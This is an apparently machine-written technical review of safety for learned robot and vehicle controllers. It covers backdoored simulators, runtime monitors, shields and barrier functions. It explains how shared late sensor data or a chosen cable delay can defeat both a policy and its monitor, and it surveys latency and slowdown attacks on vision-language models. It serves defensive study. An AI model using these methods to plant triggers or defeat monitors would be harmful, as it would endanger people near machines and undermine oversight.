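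Tampered steps are easier to find than to recognise. In the intersection task, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps and random movements took up another 2.3%, so a random sample of 90 steps would have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered step. To recognise the tampering, engineers could repeat the sampled steps in a second simulator from a different developer and compare the results. Ordinary differences between simulators would cause many false alarms, so engineers would have to look for a pattern in which the same object is in view and a loss of control follows unless the policy takes one particular action. Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that detect such patterns, and expect that keeping false alarms low will be hard.

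Controlling the supply chain means building the simulator from reviewed code, recording which version trained each policy and restricting who can change the code. These controls make it harder for an outsider to substitute a tampered copy. They don't help if reviewers miss an attack in the original code or if the attacker has permission to change the code.

Testing the finished policy for triggers is harder still. If the trigger never appears in ordinary tests, they measure only normal performance, no matter how many are run. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. In the Atari experiments, the trigger was a 6×6 checkerboard in a corner of the screen. A 6×6 square of black and white pixels has 2³⁶ possible patterns, about 69 billion, and testing one every millisecond would take more than two years. A policy may respond to patterns that resemble its trigger, which would shorten the search,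 but an attacker can also use a real object of any shape as a trigger.

Some automated defences try to detect or remove triggers without knowing what they are. Rathbun and colleagues point out that these methods need clean training data for comparison, which a user with a tampered simulator does not have. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that attackers can design triggers to evade these defences.

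### What developers would need to disclose

Public information does not show how many robots and vehicles in service are still learning. A phrase like "learning on the job" can describe a policy that changes all day, or one that engineers retrain when the product changes and then freeze. These two kinds of policy differ greatly in how exposed they are to false rewards.

For each product, developers could state whether the policy's parameters change after installation, how often, and whether anyone tests a new version before machines receive it. If the parameters change, developers should also name the source of the reward or labels and the networks that carry those signals. Outsiders could then tell whether an attacker in the field could influence what the machine learns.

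To deal with backdoors, a developer would have to record the simulator, the starting model and any outside training service used for each policy, with version numbers. If someone later found a backdoor in a simulator, owners would need these records to work out which machines had learned from it and which frozen policies to replace.

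## The view that a simpler controller should contain the learned one

Backdoors, false rewards and poor simulators all do harm by eventually making the policy give a dangerous command. Some engineers therefore concentrate on catching that command. They add a program that watches the machine and takes over before an accident becomes unavoidable, and they keep it simple enough to check thoroughly. Such a monitor could have stopped the TurtleBot3 with the printed-patch backdoor before it hit the obstacle, even if the policy had still driven toward it.

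The idea suits policies that keep changing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that the safety check does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not repeat the check each time that controller changes. The 16-robot fleet that received a new policy every 50 training steps could have kept one monitor throughout. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

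### Monitor, switch and fallback

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses the latest measurements to work out whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe if the command went ahead.
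3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motors. Otherwise, the switch disconnects the learned controller and passes on the fallback controller's command.
4. After a takeover, the monitor decides when the learned controller may resume.

The second step is that the monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, so it must treat many states as unsafe even though nothing has gone wrong in them yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time.

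Designs differ on the fourth step. In the traditional version, the fallback keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* by Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019). Their own version retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in control and then hands control back, so the policy is no longer frozen and depends on training feedback again. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the learned controller resumes once the system is safe and stable. If it resumes too readily, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which wears out motors.

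The fallback can be much less capable than the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for robots that run on large general-purpose models, and stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. A laundry-folding arm may only need a fallback that holds it still. Engineers normally have to prove beforehand that the fallback is safe, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. In its simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though their neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

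### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action against a list of safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing it either before the learner, where it offers only safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Engineers compute the list by describing the task as a game. The controller picks its own actions, and an opponent trying to cause a collision picks everything else, such as the movements of other cars. An action is safe if the controller can still avoid collisions from then on, whatever the opponent does. In contrast, training a policy with a safety constraint, as in *PNAct*, puts the limit only inside the policy.

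A shield can protect the machine during training too, but removing it afterwards is risky. In the simulations of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only shielded learners always obeyed the safety rule. When the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, violations returned. Phasing the shield out instead reduced the violations but did not prevent them all.

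Some shields accept a small risk so that they block fewer actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world with lava, and a few violations occurred during training. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava, so its reward alone was a poor guide to its safety.

### Control barrier functions

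A control barrier function gives a more gradual kind of protection. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, h qualifies if, in every state, at least one available command u satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

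where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may only fall slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues proved that a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it if a sufficiently smooth controller always satisfies the inequality.

For a car that can brake at 6 m/s², a suitable h is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, or d − v²/12. If α(h) is simply h per second, the inequality limits the car's acceleration to 6(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives:

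| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

At every step, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. It leaves the commands unchanged if the policy already brakes early enough. If the policy brakes too late, the filter makes increasingly large corrections instead of taking over abruptly.

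### Evidence from an aircraft, a pendulum and a rover

One rescue involved a human pilot rather than a learned policy. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

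Hobbs and colleagues list the ground-collision avoidance system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot's comment helps explain why non-interference ranks above preventing collisions. He or she said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore asked test pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, after an alert pilot would already have reacted.

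In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied Simplex to two machines whose neural-network controllers had learned from rewards in simulation. On each machine, a hypervisor (software that runs separate systems side by side) split the single computer into two isolated parts, one for the neural network and one for the monitor and fallback.

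The first machine balanced a pendulum. Its monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds, switched to the fallback when the index reached 1, and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. After a hard push, the network made the pendulum less stable, and the fallback recovered it. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

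The second machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Near a wall or obstacle, its safety software limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. In an ordinary run, the software never stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the software cut the speed several times, mostly in the bends, and the rover reached the end without a safety stop.

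These are individual demonstrations, and Nesti and colleagues give no intervention rate over many runs. The Auto GCAS account also gives no activation rate per flight hour. The available rates come from simulations of delay.

### When the monitor gets the same late data

The main objection is that the monitor may rely on the same late or false data as the controller. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres. The monitor allows 0.3 seconds between a measurement and the brakes taking hold. The car covers 6 metres in that time, so the monitor intervenes when the measured distance falls to 39.3 metres.

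If the delay is really 0.8 seconds, the car covers 16 metres before the brakes take hold, and only 23.3 metres remain. It needs 10 metres more than that to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. The monitor's program has no bug, and a proof that it is correct under the assumed delay would still be valid. The policy probably doesn't help, because it uses the same outdated measurement, in which the obstacle is farther away.

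A barrier function has the same weakness. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) that under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the safe set. In the car example, if a measurement is half a second older than assumed, the edge of that set moves 10 metres, into the obstacle.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and even a small share of such failures can cancel most of a monitor's benefit. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in a million hours. If 5% of the policy's mistakes come from late data that also causes the monitor to miss them, those mistakes alone cause an accident about every 20,000 hours, which is 50 times as often.

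Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, proved a related result about software. Their monitor uses a simpler, lidar-based detector to check a learned obstacle detector. Suppose a fault in an earlier processing stage has corrupted the learned detector. If the monitor doesn't use that stage, the fault can't cause an unsafe action. If it does, the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the probability that the learned detector's error reaches the driving commands and f₃ is the probability that the faulty stage also corrupts the monitor. If the learned detector and the monitor both used a late measurement, f₃ could be close to 1, and the monitor would add almost no protection.

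The proof covers software stages, but the same reasoning applies to a shared sensor. The learned driving system in Bansal and colleagues' simulation uses lidar as well as cameras, so the lidar is a possible common cause of failure. They exclude this case by assuming that all sensors provide "correct and timely measurements". The rover has the same gap because both halves of its computer steer by one lidar, although its hypervisor stops an intruder in the neural network's half from altering the monitor.

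### Shields built for late observations

If the delay has a known limit, engineers can include it in the shield. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) does this by basing the shield's decisions on the augmented state. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state that the machine could now be in. In the paper's example, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per half-second step, so if the latest observation is three steps old, the pedestrian may be anywhere within 3 metres of the last known position.

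The guarantee holds for anything the pedestrian or the other car does that the model allows. It also holds if an attacker chooses the delays, as long as every observation is correct, arrives in order, and is delayed no longer than the limit. A shield like this with a limit of 0.8 seconds would have made the car in the braking example stop in time.

The protection makes the machine more cautious. In a grid world where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child who chases it, Cano Córdoba and colleagues averaged 100 runs of 2,000 steps for each delay:

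| Delay in steps | Shield interventions | Treasures collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 107.5 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 114.1 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 122.0 | 26.8 |

The shield overrode 4.5% of actions without delay and 6.1% with a delay of three steps, while the robot collected 37% less treasure.

Computing the shield also takes longer as the delay grows, exponentially longer in the worst case, although the method saves time by discarding states from which safety cannot be guaranteed even at shorter delays. For the pedestrian example, computation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. That is acceptable when the shield is computed before driving, but the model included only one car and one pedestrian.

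The shields prevented every collision in the driving scenarios the researchers tried, all in the CARLA simulator. To allow for model errors, the researchers assumed that the car could brake at only 2 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 metres, three times as far as at 6 m/s². Rounding errors still occasionally led the shield into states where it had no safe action, though no accident followed. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), also tests its driving shields in simulated vehicles.

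### Switching when an observation is overdue

A shield designed for the longest possible delay is wasteful if long delays are rare. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a timer instead. If an observation arrives before the timer runs out, the learned policy acts on it. If not, a rule-based controller takes over until a condition, such as a clear road, allows the policy to return.

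The designer has to choose the time limit and the fallback. Su and colleagues considered two time limits, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and two fallback controllers. They modeled the switch as a Markov decision process whose actions are the four combinations of these settings, and estimated its probabilities from simulated driving and an assumed distribution of delays. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates the properties of such a model, to find which goals the switch could meet together. With delays averaging 0.2 seconds, the switch could keep the probability of leaving the lane to 17.4% while meeting three other targets, but it could not meet a slightly stricter set that included a limit of 16.9%. Treating such a figure as a hard limit is useful for comparing designs, but it does not show that any of them is safe.

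They then tested the recommended mix of settings on a simulated highway, with a policy trained without delay. The table gives the 10th percentile of time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would meet at their current speeds.

| Average delay | Time to collision, policy alone | With switch | Lane departure, policy alone | With switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 17.6 s | 17.3 s | 0.6% | 4.1% |
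| 0.20 s | 14.5 s | 23.7 s | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.30 s | 12.7 s | 37.7 s | 28.5% | 35.7% |

The switch kept the car much farther from other vehicles at the longer delays, but made it leave its lane more often at every delay. The fallback rules used only the gap to other vehicles and the time to collision, so they did little to improve steering. At an average delay of 0.1 seconds, the switch also brought the car closer to other vehicles.

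Long delays were common in this experiment. Su and colleagues assumed a roughly exponential distribution, under which delays with a mean of 0.2 seconds exceed 0.1 seconds about 61% of the time. Their model also assigns a penalty of 1 to each use of the policy and 2 to each use of a fallback, and the four combinations had penalties between 1.85 and 1.93. If these are averages per decision, the fallback made about 85% to 93% of the decisions. The results are therefore better evidence about mostly rule-based driving than about a policy that needs occasional help.

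The timer also does not solve the problem of shared data, because after the timer runs out, the fallback still waits for the same late observation before acting.

### Independent sensors, timers and margins

The most direct reply to the objection is to give the monitor its own sensor, with a separate connection and clock. This works if the fallback can rely on that sensor alone, which may mean driving more slowly. The lidar detector of Bansal and colleagues is guaranteed to detect only obstacles above a certain height, which increases with distance. The car can therefore be guaranteed to stop in time only up to a certain speed.

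Keeping the monitor independent of the learned system also causes unnecessary stops. An earlier version of their system braked fully for any obstacle that the learned detector had missed, even one in a neighbouring lane. The new version lets the monitor use the learned system's lane markings, which their theory allows because obstacle detection does not depend on them. But the lane markings and obstacle detections come from the same network and the same sensor data, so one late frame could make both wrong. Designers will often be tempted to share data like this because it makes the machine more useful.

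A watchdog timer, which triggers the fallback when expected messages stop, is much cheaper than a second sensor. Hobbs and colleagues describe regular "heartbeat" signals for this purpose, along with checks that incoming values are plausible. But if a lidar sends a reading every 0.1 seconds and each one is 0.8 seconds old, the heartbeat still looks normal. To detect the delay, the watchdog needs the time of each measurement from a reliable clock.

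A wider margin helps only up to the delay it allows for. In the braking example, each extra 0.1 seconds of delay uses up 2 metres of road, and an attacker who can delay messages indefinitely can exceed any margin.

Together, a watchdog and a margin can guarantee that the car stops before a stationary obstacle. Suppose the watchdog orders full braking whenever the newest measurement is more than 0.5 seconds old, the brakes need up to 0.3 seconds to take hold, and the monitor intervenes at 49.3 metres. In the worst case, the data stop just before the monitor would have acted, and the car covers 16 metres before the brakes take hold. That leaves 33.3 metres, which is enough to stop. The 0.5 seconds must also cover the time between measurements. The simulated lidar of Bansal and colleagues took only two readings a second, which would use up all of it.

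This guarantee depends on correct timestamps and positions, working brakes and a dry road. It also lets anyone who can delay the data stop the car at will. Stopping is usually better than a collision at 39 km/h, but braking hard on a motorway for no visible reason is also dangerous.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping is unsafe for some machines. The pendulum falls over if its motor stops, so its fallback has to keep balancing it, using fresh measurements every few milliseconds. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its fallback could fly it in safe circles. They also suggest that a spacecraft's fallback could put it into a safe orbit. Unlike a parked car, a circling aircraft still needs to know its attitude and speed, so bad data can affect its fallback too.

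Bad data can even make the fallback cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation unit must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS is therefore required not to activate when a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible when a pilot on board can still fly the aircraft. If a learned policy replaced the pilot, Auto GCAS would switch off just when the policy might be receiving the same bad data. An aircraft without a pilot therefore needs a second source of attitude and speed, or a fallback that works with very little information.

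### Testing whether monitor and controller fail together

Engineers can first list what the policy, monitor and fallback each depend on, including clocks, power supplies, networks and processors. Anything on more than one list is a possible common cause of failure. Engineers can then disturb each shared item, for example by delaying the lidar by various amounts, freezing its last reading, shifting its clock or flooding the network.

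Each run needs separate scores for the policy and the monitor. The policy fails if it proposes a command that would lead to a collision. The monitor fails if its distance estimate is wrong by more than its margin, whatever the policy proposes. Suppose the policy fails 50 times and the monitor 40 in 1,000 runs, with faults as frequent as in real use. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about two runs. If both fail in 30 runs, the failures clearly share a cause.

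Showing that the policy and the monitor rarely fail together is harder. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the policy's dangerous mistakes, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 such mistakes and see it catch them all. Ordinary driving produces too few, so most would have to come from simulation or deliberately introduced faults.

None of the studies described here ran this test. Nesti and colleagues attacked the network's output but not the lidar, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that sensors work. Su and colleagues came closest by delaying observations that both controllers used, but they measured the combined driving performance and did not count joint failures.

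Attacks need a stricter standard than accidental faults because an attacker can choose which fault to cause. If delaying the signal on one cable or changing one clock defeats both the policy and the monitor, the design fails the test, however rarely that fault would occur by accident.

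## How much trained controllers lose when observations arrive late

Engineers who set a monitor's margin or a shield's delay limit need to know how much delay a trained controller can tolerate. The most detailed measurements come from robot arms that run vision-language-action models, where much of the delay is the model's own computing time. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to choose its actions on a consumer graphics card, and that some other models take over 300.

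### A benchmark with moving targets

Most robot benchmarks don't show how much this delay hurts performance, because nothing in the scene moves while the model computes. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added moving targets to four tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The robot had to drop a package into a moving basket, place a bowl on a moving plate, pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, or pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet. Target speeds ranged from 0.001 m/s, which is almost still, to 0.2 m/s. The study tested three public models, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, with delays of up to 250 milliseconds and 200 attempts per condition.

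All three models learned these tasks by imitating demonstrations in which the objects stood still. The results are therefore evidence about frozen policies, but not specifically about reinforcement learning.

When the target was almost still, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points on any task. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% for placing the bowl on the plate, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% for picking up the moving bowl.

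Other experiments also found little harm where the task did not demand quick reactions. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made simulated robots hold still for a quarter of a second whenever the model computed, and success rates on ordinary LIBERO tasks changed by −3.7 to +1.2 points. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports nine or ten successes in ten attempts at every added delay up to two seconds. With so few attempts, even ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%.

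### Stale observations and pauses

Each time one of these models computes, it produces an action chunk, a sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first H of them and then switches to a new chunk. Every action in a chunk relies on the same camera image, so the later ones use older information. If the delay is L steps, the actions are L, L + 1, and so on up to L + H − 1 steps old when the robot carries them out. Wen and colleagues call their average age observation staleness:

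(H − 1)/2 + L

In the benchmark, each chunk has H = 5 actions and each action lasts 50 milliseconds, so the image is on average 100 milliseconds old even without any computing delay. A computing delay of 100 milliseconds raises the average to 200 milliseconds, in which time a plate moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm. By the last action of the chunk, the image is 300 milliseconds old and the plate has moved 3 cm, the largest error the task allows. The basket task tolerates much larger errors because the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide.

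In synchronous execution, the simplest way to run these models, the arm also pauses while the model computes. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, it waits four steps for every five actions, and π0.5's average approach speed in the basket task fell by 34%. The model moves the arm at nearly the same pace however fast the target goes, so the arm couldn't keep up with the basket or the drawer.

Wen and colleagues combined the two effects by treating delay as if it made the target faster. Their formula multiplies the target's speed by

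λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·I/H

where s is the staleness, s₀ is its value without computing delay, and I is the number of steps the robot waits per chunk. The constants a and b measure how sensitive a model is to stale observations and to pauses on a given task. For π0.5 placing the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the staleness and adds two waiting steps per five actions, so λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 1.46. Hitting a plate that moves at 0.1 m/s is then about as hard as hitting one at 0.146 m/s without delay. For picking up the bowl, λ is only 1.26. For the drawer, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so almost all the harm comes from pauses.

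For delays not used to fit it, the formula predicted π0.5's success with a typical error of 5.7 points. It fit GR00T N1.7 less well, because an unfamiliar starting position for the target was often enough to make that model fail.

### Moving while the model computes

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses. The robot keeps carrying out its old chunk while the model computes the next one, and then skips the new actions whose time has already passed. In the lazy version, the model starts computing just early enough to finish when the current chunk runs out. In the continuous version, it starts again as soon as it has finished, which gives fresher information if the delay is short:

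| Computing delay | Average staleness, synchronous or lazy | Average staleness, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 50 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 275 ms |
| 250 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms |

In the basket task at 0.1 m/s with a 200-millisecond delay, lazy execution raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2, but by only two percentage points for GR00T N1.7. In the bowl-placing task, where stale images matter more, continuous execution with a 50-millisecond delay beat synchronous execution with no delay. At 200 milliseconds, neither version reliably recovered the losses on the two bowl tasks.

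Continuous execution at a delay of 50 milliseconds needs 20 computations a second, compared with four for lazy execution. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Lee (2026) tested closed-loop control over 43,200 simulated or physical episodes and found that overlapping computation with movement involves trade-offs among accuracy, speed and energy, and that no setting is best for every purpose.

Asynchronous execution can also reduce success. With an almost still basket and a delay of 250 milliseconds, π0.5 succeeded 76% of the time with asynchronous execution and 91% with synchronous execution, probably because the asynchronous robot skipped the first half of every chunk after the first and used only the model's longer-range predictions. Jumps between chunks can also make the motion jerky. Real-time chunking smooths these jumps by making each new chunk continue the old one, but as Zhu and colleagues point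 out, it still can't react to anything that happens after the computation starts.

### Shorter chunks and faster models

Cutting H from 5 actions to 2 lowers the average staleness by 75 milliseconds. In synchronous execution, the robot also stops two and a half times as often per action, so shorter chunks work better when the robot can move during computation. Very long chunks clearly reduce success. In simulated tests, *vla.cpp* reports 49 successes in 50 attempts when the robot carried out 16 actions per image, but only 19 when it carried out all 50 actions. Success rose and fell irregularly up to 32 actions, so the shortest chunk was not necessarily the best.

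Faster software helps directly. Wen and colleagues measured π0.5's 99th-percentile computing time, which only one computation in a hundred exceeds. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, a program called FlashRT cut it from 60.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. On an H100, a data-centre chip, it fell from 66.3 to 17.9. A slow network can wipe out this gain, as their figures for placing the bowl at 0.075 m/s show:

| Where the model runs | Total delay | Success in simulation |
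|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 nearby, over Wi-Fi | 37.8 ms | 95.0% |
| Jetson AGX Thor computer on the robot | 72.8 ms | 84.5% |
| Shared H100 over 5G, at most five computations a second | 42.9 ms | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 217.9 ms | 41.5% |

Each row uses the execution mode that worked best for that system. The network delays are estimates, and the simulation rounded every delay up to a whole number of 50-millisecond steps.

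### Checks in a second simulator and on a real arm

Delay also impaired DynamicVLA, a model trained with moving objects, when Wen and colleagues tested it in a different simulator, Isaac Sim. Under synchronous execution, a delay of 240 milliseconds lowered the speed at which it still succeeded half the time from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for dropping a can into a box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for picking up a can.

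MolmoAct2 also controlled a real SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm, while a motor pulled the target along a straight 30 cm path. The model needed 209 milliseconds to compute, so the tests used total delays of 267, 367 and 467 milliseconds, with five attempts per setting. Every attempt with a still target succeeded. At 0.02 m/s, raising the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced successful grasps of a small bag from three to none, and successful drops of the bag into a bowl from five to three. When the bowl moved at 0.05 m/s, the arm succeeded twice with synchronous execution at 267 milliseconds, four times with lazy execution and five times with continuous execution.

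With only five attempts, a gap of three successes, such as three against none, would occur by chance about one time in six if the delay made no difference. The results mostly point in the same direction as the simulations, which makes them more convincing together than individually, but they cannot show how large the effect is on real hardware.

### Controllers that learned from rewards

The effect of stale observations should carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning, because a plate moves 2 cm in 200 milliseconds however the robot learned. The effect of pauses may carry over less well, because it depends partly on the steady pace that the models copied from demonstrations. A policy rewarded for catching moving targets could learn to speed up or aim ahead.

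There is little direct evidence from physical robots. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot policy that made ten decisions a second and moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds of computing time, although it had not been trained with varied delays. When the researchers raised the computing time to 60 milliseconds, the robot jittered and performed substantially worse. The total delay would have been about 95 milliseconds, still less than one decision period. The paper gives no success rates for the comparison.

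Better figures exist for world-model controllers, which use a learned model of how the machine responds to actions. In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze two such controllers, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, then delayed, dropped and reordered their commands. TD-MPC2 plans several actions ahead but normally sends only the first. Under these faults, it kept an average of 28% of its normal return on three simulated bodies (a dog, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper).

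The planner had worked out what would happen if the machine carried out one sequence of actions, and the machine then carried out another. The researchers' remedy is to send the whole plan, so that the machine can continue with it until a newer one arrives. This raised the average to 73%. An older buffering method reached 72%, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the later actions at all. The returns on the walker show where the remedy fails:

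| Command delay | Return, next action only | Return, whole plan sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 965 | 974 |
| Always 1 step | 603 | 824 |
| Always 2 steps | 306 | 292 |
| Always 3 steps | 194 | 84 |
| Random | 290 | 790 |

A constant delay of one step reduced the return by over a third. Sending the whole plan as a remedy reduced the return further when the delay was a constant three steps. It also cut the average return under faults from 256 to 52 for controllers trained with a constant two-step delay, perhaps because it corrected for a delay that they had already learned to allow for.

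DreamerV3 fails in a different way, because it updates its estimate of the situation from the last command and the new observation. If the machine carried out a different command, DreamerV3 attributes the change to the wrong action. Having the machine report which action it carried out recovered between 13% and 19% of the normal return under random delay, packet loss and reordering. This did almost nothing for constant delays, and it helped less when the reports themselves came late. All these tests used simulated machines.

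Controllers may perform poorly even at delays that were included in their training. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* includes a controller that received only a stack of recent observations and was trained with delays that varied between 0 and 20 steps. Its performance fell sharply when the delays in testing stayed between 10 and 20 steps.

### Inputs that make a model compute longer

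An attacker can lengthen the delay without touching the network or the scheduler, by putting something in view that takes longer to process. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attacks. Many object detectors propose candidate boxes and then remove the duplicates, so thousands of false candidates add processing time. A language model takes longer when it generates more text. The answer may still be correct, in which case checking only the answer would miss the attack.

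Slowing one stage of a pipeline by a large factor may slow the whole pipeline by much less. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the total time is multiplied by 1 + f(A − 1). SlowTrack, an attack on object tracking, made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower. These figures are consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the total time. Another attack multiplied the number of candidate boxes by 188, and total processing time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

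The evidence of crashes comes from simulators. Simulated cars crashed about 95% of the time under the SlowTrack attack, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. Another attack, which projects patterns into the scene, delayed perception by 2.5 seconds on average, and 97% of the simulated runs ended in a collision. On a real vehicle testbed, false data sent between cars delayed processing by more than three seconds per frame, but that result is a measured delay, not a collision. None of the perception attacks that Gu and colleagues tabulate had a full road test.

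Such attacks may also transfer poorly between detectors. Gu and colleagues describe an independent re-examination of four attacks on detectors. The attacks did not work across different versions or sizes of the same detector family, and each of three defences cancelled their effect on the number of reported objects. According to calculations in the re-examination, the attacks could not produce enough candidates to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a graphics processor removed duplicates.

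Models that reason in words are easier to slow down. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) added readable text to 3,000 road images and asked three vision-language models for a driving decision. The models took 1.15 to 6.96 times as long to answer, depending on the model and the text. In a test with a live camera in a static office and a printed sign about two metres away, the three models took 2.03, 2.06 and 4.74 times as long.

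Han and colleagues measured the added computing time and inferred the danger from it, without using the model's answers to control a moving vehicle. In one of their examples, the model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the image contained harmless random text and 47.7 seconds when it contained the attack text. A model that needs eight seconds even without the attack can't steer a car, so the harm would depend on whether a faster controller keeps the vehicle safe in the meantime. They recommend a hard limit on time and output length, with a simpler policy taking over when the model reaches it.

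Making a robot stop is different from making its model compute for longer, though the robot is equally useless during either. Gu and colleagues cite an attack in which short, safety-related phrases in a robot's audio triggered protective halts in up to 98.3% of trials. Another attack used altered images to make robot models ignore later instructions, succeeding 76.2% of the time on average. Neither attack was shown to make the model compute for longer, so a limit on computing time would not prevent them.

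### What to measure on machines in service

These experiments measure the effect of a given delay, but not how often it occurs in deployed machines. To find out, operators would have to use synchronised clocks to record when the camera took each image and when the machine carried out each action that relied on it. The difference between the two times is the age of the image when the machine acts. Computing time alone leaves out delays in the sensor, network and motor, and the time an action waits for earlier actions in its chunk to finish.

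The safe limit on observation age must be calculated from the task. In the bowl example, a tolerance of 3 cm and a plate speed of 0.1 m/s give a limit of 300 milliseconds. At 0.2 m/s, the limit is 150 milliseconds. The log must therefore also include the speed of nearby objects, so that operators could count how often the observation age exceeded the limit at that moment.

An average would not show whether the late actions were scattered or consecutive, and consecutive ones are more dangerous. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of missed deadlines, how late the worst results were, the longest run of consecutive misses and the time to recover. Operators should also record whether a fallback took over, because a late result can lead to either a safe stop or a collision.

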